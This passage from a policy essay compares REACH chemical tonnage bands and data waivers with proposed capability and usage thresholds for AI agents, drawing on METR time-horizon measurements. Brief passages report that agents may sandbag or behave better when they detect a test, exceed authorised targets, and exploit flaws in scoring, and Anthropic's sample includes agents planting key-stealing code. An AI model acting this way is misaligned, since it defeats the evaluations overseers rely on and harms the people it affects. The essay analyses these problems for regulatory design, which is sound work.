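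A registrant can use any one of three grounds. It can show that exposure is absent or insignificant in every use throughout the substance's life and always well below a relevant safe level (a DNEL or PNEC). It can show that the substance stays under strictly controlled conditions from manufacture to disposal. Or, if the substance is locked into an article, as a metal compound might be in glass, it can show that none of the substance escapes, that exposure is very unlikely and that factories handle it under strict control.

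The first of these grounds is nearly circular. The registrant must show that exposure is far below a safe level, but the test it wants to skip is often the one that would establish that level. Annex XI therefore rules out some shortcuts. For example, a DNEL from a 28-day study cannot justify omitting the 90-day study, because harm that takes three months to develop may not appear within one month. The other two grounds avoid this problem because they rest on proof that the substance is contained. Evidence of low exposure can therefore replace some hazard data, but mostly when containment is nearly complete.

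The sealed fluid might qualify for a containment-based waiver. ECHA uses a compressor fluid as its example of such waivers in its guidance on leaving out tests. The buyer of the 5,000 tonnes would have to document how the equipment is sealed, maintained and disposed of, and the registrant would have to pass the conditions of use down the supply chain.

Under Articles 17 and 18, REACH requires much less information about intermediates, substances that a plant makes only to turn into something else, if the maker keeps them under strictly controlled conditions. The plant must contain the intermediate by technical means throughout its life, including during cleaning, sampling and waste disposal, and let only trained and authorised staff handle it. If the intermediate never leaves the site, the company submits the information it already has and runs no new tests, whatever the tonnage. If more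 than 1,000 tonnes a year travel between sites, the company must add the Annex VII data, but not the data in Annexes VIII to X.

In an example from ECHA's registration guidance, a company makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance and uses 1,700 as a contained intermediate, leaving 600 for other purposes. The 600 tonnes determine which data the company needs, so it falls in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band and does not have to submit the Annex X data. If the containment does not meet the conditions, all 2,300 tonnes count toward the band.

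The registrant declares that it meets the conditions, and can rely on the customer's statement when an intermediate goes to a customer's site. National authorities decide how companies must back up these declarations. Checking them requires an inspector to visit the plant, which takes far more work than checking an invoice. Every refinement that brings the bands closer to real exposure makes the system less simple, and simplicity is what made tonnage attractive.

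Beyond the small laboratory quantities described earlier, Article 9 lets a company make or import a substance for research and development on products and processes for five years without registering it. The amount must fit the purpose, and the company must notify ECHA of the quantity and name the customers taking part. ECHA can require that only those customers' staff handle the substance, that it never reaches the public and that the company collects what is left at the end. It can also extend the period by up to five years, or ten for medicines and for substances that are never put on the market. If 2 of a company's 11 tonnes go to such research, it registers the other 9 and stays in the lowest band.

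Most of the adjustments for exposure therefore reduce the data a company must supply. A company that can prove containment may avoid expensive tests at any tonnage, but wide consumer use of a low-volume product can at most restore the standard data requirements for the lowest band. Companies have good reason to claim the reductions, and they do so in dossiers they write themselves.

### How many dossiers meet the requirements

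By the last deadline in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances, far more than the older system had ever documented. ECHA checks that each new dossier is complete before it issues a registration number, but it checks whether the data are adequate only later, in compliance checks on a sample of dossiers. In practice, "no data, no market" has meant that a company needs a complete dossier, which may still contain poor data.

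For years the law required ECHA to check at least 5% of the registrations in each band, as *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers* describes. In 2018 ECHA evaluated 286 dossiers and asked for more information on 211 of them, or 74%, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. Assent, which sells compliance software, adds that ECHA responded with a plan to check about 30% of all registered substances by 2027. The Commission raised the legal minimum to 20% of dossiers in 2020.

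The 74% figure probably overstates the general failure rate, because ECHA picks many dossiers when it has concerns about the substance and concentrates on those that matter most for health and the environment. A better estimate needs a random sample, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) produced one with the German Environment Agency. BfR first checked 1,814 dossiers at 1,000 tonnes or more, then 2,053 at 100 to 1,000 tonnes.

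In *REACH Compliance*, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) examined eight kinds of data for the second group, including mutations, harm to reproduction, biodegradation and harm to aquatic life. They first checked every dossier for the standard studies, then drew 500 dossiers at random and examined the reasons companies gave for using other data or none. On average, 45% of the entries met the requirements, 24% did not, and 31% needed a deeper scientific review before the team could decide.

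These averages are per entry, and each dossier has eight entries. Since 46% of dossiers failed on the entry for harm to aquatic life, at least 46% failed on one or more entries. The share is higher if any of the remaining dossiers failed on a different entry.

Harm to reproduction, one of the most serious effects a chemical can have, had the lowest failure rate, at 9%, but only 14% of those entries clearly met the requirements. For 76%, the researchers could not tell from the dossier whether the company had complied.

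Interim results in BfR (2018) suggest that the top band did worse than the band below it. At 1,000 tonnes and over, 31% of the data met the requirements and 32% did not. At 100 to 1,000 tonnes, the figures were 44% and 19%, though further checks later raised the second to 24%. The comparison is rough, because the researchers revised their method between the two groups and the top band has more requirements to meet. Still, the results do not support the hope that the companies with the largest volumes, and the most money to spend on tests, would supply the best data.

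Much of the trouble comes from waivers and substitutes for standard tests. Oertel and colleagues found an accepted standard test on the registered substance itself in only 12% of entries. In 57%, companies gave a reason for not testing or relied on other evidence. The most common method was read-across, in which a company uses a study of a chemically similar substance. This is often good science, and the law encourages it to spare animals. Of the read-across cases they examined, 61% met the formal requirements and 17% did not. Where companies instead combined several weaker pieces of evidence, only 28% of cases met the requirements.

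The German project was lenient on waivers and substitute data. It mainly checked whether a company had supplied the justification the law requires, and did not judge whether the science behind it was right. ECHA's compliance checks go further, so some entries that passed in the German study might fail one. Because the two bodies applied different tests to different samples, the 24% and the 74% do not contradict each other.

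Checks do work when they happen. CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* relays an October 2018 statement from ECHA that a large majority of companies bring their dossiers into line once ECHA issues a decision requiring the missing information. This suggests that many companies could have supplied better data from the start but had little reason to while a check was unlikely. A company whose dossier fails a check years after registration has been able to sell the substance the whole time.

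For banded duties, setting a threshold is easier than getting good data. The data may be poor if the company writes the dossier and chooses its own exemptions, and regulators seldom check its work. Developers of AI agents would also test their own products and count their use. A scheme for agents that copied the REACH bands without a larger budget for checking would probably collect many dossiers like those the German researchers found.

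### Costs and the incentive to stay below a threshold

When the Commission proposed REACH in 2003, it expected the chemical industry to face direct costs of about €2.3 billion over eleven years. Its 2018 review estimated that meeting the first two deadlines alone had cost about that much, before the many low-volume substances were due. Long-term animal studies are especially expensive, though companies spread the cost by sharing data, and ECHA charges lower fees for joint registrations.

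The cost of data rises in steps. A company that goes from 60 to 90 tonnes needs no new data, but one that goes from 99 to 100 must meet all the requirements of Annex IX. If the added studies cost €500,000, the company might reasonably turn down an order that would bring it to 100 tonnes.

A company might also divide its business between subsidiaries. ECHA requires a company to count the tonnage from its factories together, but each subsidiary is a separate legal entity. If two subsidiaries each import 9 tonnes, neither has to produce a safety report, although a single importer of 18 tonnes would.

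To find out how common this is, an investigator would look for an unusual number of registrants just below 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. The German studies don't show this because they examined the contents of dossiers, not the distribution of volumes. Outsiders would struggle to check because ECHA publishes tonnages as bands and companies keep the exact figures confidential. A regulator trying to detect the same behaviour among AI developers would need exact usage figures, added up across related companies.

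Narrower bands would weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold, because each threshold would add fewer requirements. Alternatively, the law could add up the tonnage of companies under common ownership. That would prevent a firm from avoiding a threshold by splitting its tonnage among subsidiaries, but not by stopping at 99 tonnes.

### Postponed reforms

The Commission announced a full revision of REACH in its 2020 chemicals strategy and postponed it several times. It drafted a proposal in September 2025, but its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the draft on 26 September. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the proposal would not appear at all. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), she said reopening the law would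 be wrong when companies need legal certainty. Germany in particular had pressed for this outcome.

The Commission plans to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which it can do without a vote of the full Parliament. Changes to the registration procedure now look unlikely, as does a duty to register polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. Under Article 6, companies register a polymer's building blocks but not the polymer itself, so a plant could make a million tonnes of a plastic without registering it.

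The Commission could still require more data for the lowest bands, however, because those requirements are in the annexes. Adding an inhalation test for sprays to Annex VII would close part of the gap in the shoe spray example without changing the bands. It would also raise some companies' costs on volumes that earn them little, so it would fit poorly with a simplification exercise.

Britain copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU, but lost access to ECHA's database. Companies there have to register substances again with full data, though many had already registered them in the EU. The government first set the deadlines for 2023–2027, then moved them to 2026–2030, and has now moved them to 2029–2031. Until those deadlines pass, British regulators will lack much of the information that the rest of the system depends on.

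The British government has also consulted on requiring less data. Under the alternative registration model from Defra, the environment department, the data required for a substance above 10 tonnes would depend on whether it meets the hazard criteria in Article 14. Substances that meet the criteria would need more data, and contained intermediates would need the least in every tonnage band. Hazard would therefore affect data requirements across a far wider range of volumes than it does under Annex III.

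## Tested agent capability as the counterpart of chemical hazard

Unlike tonnage, hazard figures have to come from laboratory tests, and toxicologists have spent decades agreeing on how to produce them. The second premise of the case for agents is that capability evaluations can supply a comparable figure. The best-documented candidate is METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a person. It doesn't measure harm, but the tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an agent that can't complete ten-minute tasks is unlikely to manage a week-long intrusion into a company's network.

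### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a human expert. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. For tasks without a reliable human time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

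METR next connects the model to software that gives it tools and returns their results, and adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent on each main task, typically six to eight times, because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. Reviewers check runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct the score if it did.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. The formula in METR (2026), an analysis of how modelling choices affect the results, is equivalent to:

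chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. METR would expect an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 to pass 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Toxicologists find a half-lethal concentration in much the same way, by fitting an S-shaped curve to deaths at different concentrations and reading off the 50% point. But their horizontal axis is the amount of the substance, while METR's is the difficulty of the task, so METR's curve does not show how harm changes with the amount of agent activity.

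A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish much faster, so it does not mean that the agent works unattended for two hours. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

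### The 16-hour ceiling and the November 2026 update

In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Once an agent passes nearly all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops. Similarly, a toxicologist who gave rats only doses too small to kill any would learn only that the lethal dose was higher.

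The estimates had become very imprecise even before they reached 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to models having nearly exhausted the benchmark. Cotra adds that human completion times are more often guesses for the longest tasks. By METR's count, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more.

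On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks, extending the scale beyond 16 hours. Most of the times it gives for human completion are estimates, so its upper end is still poorly calibrated. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

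The update also includes tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models improved on those of a year earlier, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". These results are a weak basis for a legal threshold because they depend on human judgment and cover few tasks.

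### Standard methods and repeatability

Laboratories that test chemicals for REACH normally follow published methods. The OECD guideline for a 90-day study in rats, for example, specifies at least ten males and ten females at each of three or more doses, plus an untreated group. Two laboratories working independently can therefore run nearly the same experiment. No equivalent guideline exists for measuring AI agents' time horizons. METR chooses the tasks, writes the analysis and revises both as models improve.

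METR measured the same models more than once, so its revisions provide a rough test of repeatability. The models did not change between measurements in the following cases.

| What METR changed | Model | Horizon before | Horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and testing software | GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Tasks and testing software | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
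| Testing software only | o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Testing software only | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Left out the publicly available tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 7 h 11 min |
| Counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 9 h |

The last row shows that a hypothetical agent that succeeded at everything Opus 4.6 did, and also never failed an easy task, would have a shorter horizon than Opus 4.6. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. In the row above it, nearly all the difference comes from a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the result mainly illustrates how much a few tasks can matter.

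Human completion times add further error. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this kind of uncertainty throughout the calculation. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

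Results from animal studies also vary, so REACH requires registrants to allow for that variation when they set a safe exposure level. If legislators made each capability band cover a tenfold range of time horizons, as wide as REACH's bands, a 2.3-fold measurement error would misplace only agents fairly close to a boundary. Rapid progress is the greater difficulty, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, the leading agents would cross a tenfold band in about a year.

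Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

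A single score also hides differences between kinds of ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, the order reversed, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Toxicologists test effects such as liver damage and skin irritation separately, rather than averaging them, and regulate by the one that appears at the lowest exposure. A law on agents would likewise need separate tests for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and helping with biological weapons, and a high result on any one should place an agent in a high band.

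### What the "substance" would be

An agent's capacity for harm depends partly on what its owner has connected to it, whereas pure acetone has the same toxicity in every factory that buys it. A model that can find flaws in banking software can do little with them if it has no network connection, and a much weaker model can empty a bank account if somebody gives it the password.

The software surrounding a model affects its test results less than one might expect, at least between competent versions. When METR moved to different testing software, o3 scored significantly worse on the old tasks, but on the new ones its horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR also tried Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found no significant difference. These comparisons cover ways of running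 a model on the same coding tasks, not differences in permissions, such as whether an agent can read a calendar or make payments.

Testing the model alone would be simpler, since one developer could test a model that thousands of companies use. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that a component tested in isolation represents the whole system. It attributes risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and the way a company governs them.

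The better counterpart of a substance is therefore a version of a model together with its tools, permissions and computing budget. The model's developer could still supply most of the test results. A hospital that adopted the model would add a description of its own setup, much as a factory checks that its use of a solvent matches the supplier's exposure scenario. To avoid counting permissions twice, a regulator could treat the kinds of action an agent may take as part of its hazard, and the number of people and systems those actions affect as part of its exposure. For example, the ability to make payments would count as hazard, and the number of accounts affected would count as exposure.

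Test results for an agent go out of date quickly. A 2010 study of acetone still describes the acetone on sale now, whereas a developer may replace the model behind an agent overnight. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under a law on agents, a new model version or a new permission would be an obvious reason for a finding to lapse, but a reworded help message would not. Somebody would have to decide which changes between those extremes count.

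### Capability, tendency and reliability

A capability evaluation shows what an agent can do. An agent's tendency is how often it misbehaves without being asked to, and its reliability is how often it does an assigned job correctly. Capability, tendency and reliability do not necessarily rise and fall together.

OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra is the more capable of the two on Epoch's index, so a law based only on capability would put the better-behaved model in the higher band. That might still be right, because a criminal could misuse Astra's skills however well it behaves for honest customers. A score of zero in one company's test is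 also limited evidence of good behaviour. If a tester saw no violations in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1%.

Explosives are a closer chemical parallel to agent capability than poisons are. Chemists measure separately how much energy an explosive releases and how easily a knock or a spark sets it off, and a warehouse manager needs both measurements. TNT releases a great deal of energy but tolerates rough handling, while nitroglycerine can explode if dropped.

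Reliability matters most in routine work. Suppose two agents each pay 100,000 invoices a year. The weaker one sends 2% of payments to the wrong account, or 2,000 a year, and the stronger one sends 0.1%, or 100 a year. For this job the weaker agent is 20 times as hazardous, even though the stronger one might be able to break into a bank and the weaker one might not.

Capability scores are a poor guide to this kind of error. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success with internal usage data from OpenAI and Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long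 as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from Epoch's index, so the multiples are uncertain. But their direction is consistent with METR's caution that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

A 50% success rate is a strange threshold if the concern is accidents, since nobody would let an agent dispense medicines if it got half the prescriptions wrong. METR says it cannot accurately measure a 99% horizon without many more tasks, which would also have to be very short. Even an agent that was right 99% of the time would make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 prescriptions. For routine work, a regulator would learn more from error rates on the actual job than from a time horizon.

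### When tests understate the hazard

Testers under-elicit an agent when they fail to draw out what it can do, perhaps because they wrote a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too soon. METR guards against this with its practice tasks, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. A change of setup can still easily lower a result, as it did when o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Someone who buys or steals access later may also find a better setup than the tester did. So although a pass proves that an agent can do something, a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to do so with this setup.

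Toxicologists can underestimate a hazard too. Rats may refuse feed that contains a bitter chemical and so get a smaller dose than planned, and ten animals may be too few to reveal a rare effect. These are errors in the experiment, though, since being in a laboratory does not change how the chemical acts.

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The 2025 California report gives evidence that models can often detect an evaluation. In a test of capability, such a model might deliberately do badly and appear less capable than it is. In a test of tendency, it might follow rules that it would break in real use, which would make results such as Astra's zero look better than the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) treats deception during evaluations as a risk that cuts across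 all the others, because successful deception would undermine every threshold that depends on testing.

Test awareness would do the most damage in a scheme that, like REACH, lets companies test their own products and stop once the result is favourable. A developer whose agent had failed a dangerous-capability test would have little reason to find out whether it had failed on purpose. It would help to have outside testers use their own tasks and to compare test results with records of what the agent does in use.

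### Why agents have no no-effect level

To calculate a risk ratio for an agent, testers would first need a safe level of activity, perhaps a number of tool calls a year. To find it, they would need a dose-response curve plotting harm against agent activity, and no accepted curve of this kind exists.

Agent use has no standard unit of dose. Every milligram of a pure chemical is the same, but one tool call may look up the weather and another may delete a hospital's patient records. Even if regulators agreed on a unit, harm might not increase smoothly with it. A million calls might do no harm, and the next might launch a working cyberattack. In this way, a highly capable agent resembles the carcinogens for which toxicologists can find no safe dose.

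People also respond to agents in ways that a rat's liver does not respond to a chemical. Security teams repair the flaws that an agent exploits, and attackers learn better ways to use it, so a curve measured in January could be wrong by June. Results from slow experiments could also be out of date by the time they arrive. By the end of a trial as long as the standard 90-day rat study, the leading agents would have time horizons nearly 80% longer than at the start, at the current rate of doubling.

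Limits are easier to set for frequent, minor errors. A company can count wrong payments per 100,000 and decide how many it will tolerate, much as ECHA does with its indicative cancer risks. Researchers have also begun to estimate expected harm directly, but Raman and colleagues warn that, for rare catastrophes, such estimates depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

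### What companies use instead

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Companies may base these thresholds on capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the system, but Raman and colleagues found that the frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. The researchers call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and object that this focus neglects harm from ordinary models in wide use.

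Some thresholds depend on observed effects instead of a test score. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes how Anthropic's policy of July 2026 defines AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research.

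METR spent months inside Anthropic investigating how much the company's AI R&D had accelerated. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two lies in the middle of that interval. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it already has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

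With an interval that wide, a chemical assessor would apply an assessment factor and act well before the central estimate reached the limit. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety for AI thresholds for the same reason. Regulators have agreed on typical factors for chemicals in the environment, but AI developers have no agreed figure. If Anthropic's policy had applied a modest factor of 1.5, the threshold would have been a speed-up of about 1.3 times, at the bottom of METR's interval.

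Company thresholds are more like ECHA's high, moderate and low bands for substances without a safe level than like a DNEL. They put agents in a rough order of hazard, and the safeguards get stricter as the hazard rises. A law could attach duties to this order, but it could not use it to calculate a risk ratio. That would require dividing a measure of exposure, such as ten million tool calls, by a numerical hazard level, and "able to help make a biological weapon" is not a number.

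## Measured agent deployment as the counterpart of exposure

A banded scheme would need a measure of how much an agent does and whom it affects, as well as a capability score. REACH uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure largely because tonnage is easy to record and check, and an equivalent for agents would have to be about as easy to count.

### Users, tokens, tool calls or hours

The number of users is the most familiar candidate for measuring deployment, and the EU's AI Act already refers to it. It suits chatbots, since one person can read only so many answers a day, but one person can now run many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet it produced 16.5% of those users' output tokens across Codex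 and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore got roughly 20 times as much text from Codex, or more, as the average user got from ChatGPT. Among OpenAI's own staff, people at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, but a register of users would count each of them as one user.

Token use is easy to audit because providers bill by the token, but it is only weakly linked to harm. An agent that drafts a long novel produces well over 100,000 tokens, while one that deletes a customer database may need a dozen. In one week of June 2026, about 40% of Codex turns and 78% of ChatGPT turns used no external tool.

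Employees can easily inflate a token count. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) that Amazon ranked staff by their activity on an AI platform, then shut the ranking down after employees raised their scores with useless tasks. Amazon was still telling workers to stop padding their usage in October 2026, according to WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing"* (2026). A legal threshold would reverse the incentive and make companies want low counts. Understating token use would be harder than inflating it because the provider's bill is a second record, but a company could lower its count by switching to a model that writes less, or avoid the bill by running a model on its own machines.

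Tool calls are closer to harm, but one call can do far more than another. *Agents for Everyone* (2026), which analysed a workshop for curators of biological data, counted 5,816 tool calls in 153 session files, or about 38 per session. About 13% looked up scientific terms, another 13% read files, and 47% went through a general-purpose command line, where one call can fetch a single article or run a script of any length. A company could therefore stay below a tool-call threshold by having its agent send 10,000 emails with one script instead of 10,000 separate calls. Some products also don't release usable figures. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score*, which measures how intensively developers use agents, leaves out the coding tool Cursor because Cursor doesn't supply tool calls per session in a form GitKraken can score.

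Running hours depend on the speed of the hardware and software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode that makes one of its models write 2.5 times as quickly, so ten hours of writing would take four and have the same effect on the world. A regulator would also need a rule about pauses. Johnston and colleagues counted gaps of up to 30 minutes as running time and dropped longer ones. They also excluded agents that run from automated scripts with nobody at the keyboard, though a safety regulator might care about those most.

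Two other units, irreversible actions and the number of systems an agent can write to, are closer to the harm itself. To count irreversible actions, such as sending an email or a payment, somebody has to judge each action in context, because deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if a backup exists. The number of systems is easier to establish, since an auditor can read it from the permission settings before the agent acts. However, it measures how many systems the agent could reach, not how often the agent uses them, and a company could lower it by placing a hundred databases behind one connection.

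| Unit | Link to possible harm | Cost of an audit | Easy way to understate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Weak | Low: account records | Run many agents from one account |
| Tokens | Weak | Low: bills | Move work to private hardware |
| Tool calls | Moderate | Moderate: activity logs | Bundle actions into one script |
| Running hours | Weak to moderate | Moderate: logs and a rule on pauses | Use faster hardware |
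| Irreversible actions | Strong | High: judgment of each action | Classify actions as reversible |
| Systems the agent can write to | Strong for reach, none for frequency | Moderate: permission settings | Put many systems behind one connection |

None of these units is both easy to audit and closely tied to harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Tool calls look like the best compromise for deciding which companies must report in detail, especially if auditors check them against tokens. A firm that declared a million tool calls but paid for a trillion tokens would be claiming a million tokens per call, which would give an auditor reason to inspect the scripts. Companies above the threshold could then count their agents' irreversible actions and list the systems those agents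 can change. REACH similarly uses tonnage to determine which companies must prepare a chemical safety report.

### Volume, reach and conditions of use

Suppose two agents each make a million tool calls a year. One edits a game studio's code on a single server, and the other changes delivery addresses for a retailer with 300,000 customers. Their volume is the same, but the retailer's agent has a much wider reach, so a repeated error could send thousands of parcels to the wrong houses. Requiring a clerk to approve each address change would let fewer errors through to customers without reducing volume or reach. A regulator would therefore have to record conditions of use, such as approval, separately from both.

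Conditions of use are the counterpart of sealed equipment and protective gloves. The kinds of action an agent can take already count toward its hazard, so the relevant conditions here are limits on where and when it may take them. An agent confined to a copy of a database cannot corrupt the original, much as a solvent in a sealed pipe cannot reach a worker's lungs. A spending cap limits how much a single mistake can cost. A backup doesn't prevent an accident but makes it much easier to clean up, like a tray under a leaking drum. Human approval, like a glove, depends on proper use, and it gives no protection if the person clicks "yes" without reading the request.

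Developers choose many of these conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with its capability. Two companies could therefore run models with the same test results under very different controls. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes an inexpensive way to inspect some of these controls by scoring the code that directs an agent, without running the agent. An auditor could then check whether the software requests human approval, but not whether the person considers the request before approving it.

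People also relax controls as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20% of the time, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic thinks users are moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in, and it argues against laws that would require approval of every action. The company sells the product and would gain from lighter rules, but the interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying attention. Regulators should therefore base exposure estimates on the controls people keep switched on, which may differ from the ones in the manual.

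Reach is harder to observe than volume. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied it by classifying 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of downloads that went to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads.

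Stein also sorted the tools by how widely they are used and by how much is at stake, judging the stakes from an American survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people. A financial trading tool and a tool that manages permissions and sends email in Google's office software both had high stakes, but the first was downloaded mostly in Cyprus and the second had users all over the world. These measures are rough, but an outsider can produce them without asking any AI company for data. Stein tested this way of monitoring financial tools in a project with UK financial authorities. The measures' main weakness is that downloads don't show how much a tool is used. Ten thousand people might install a tool and never use it, while one bank might install it once and run it all year.

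### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to describe what deployed agents do. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. Claude read each call with its context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be working independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

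The risk score estimates how much damage an error could do but not how likely the error is, so in a toxicologist's terms it is closer to hazard than to risk. Exposure information comes from the number of calls in each cluster and the controls on those calls.

Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Most actions were low-risk, but exceptions included retrieving patients' medical records (average risk 4.4), moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory (4.8), and planting disguised code to steal access keys (6.0, with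 an autonomy score of 8.0).

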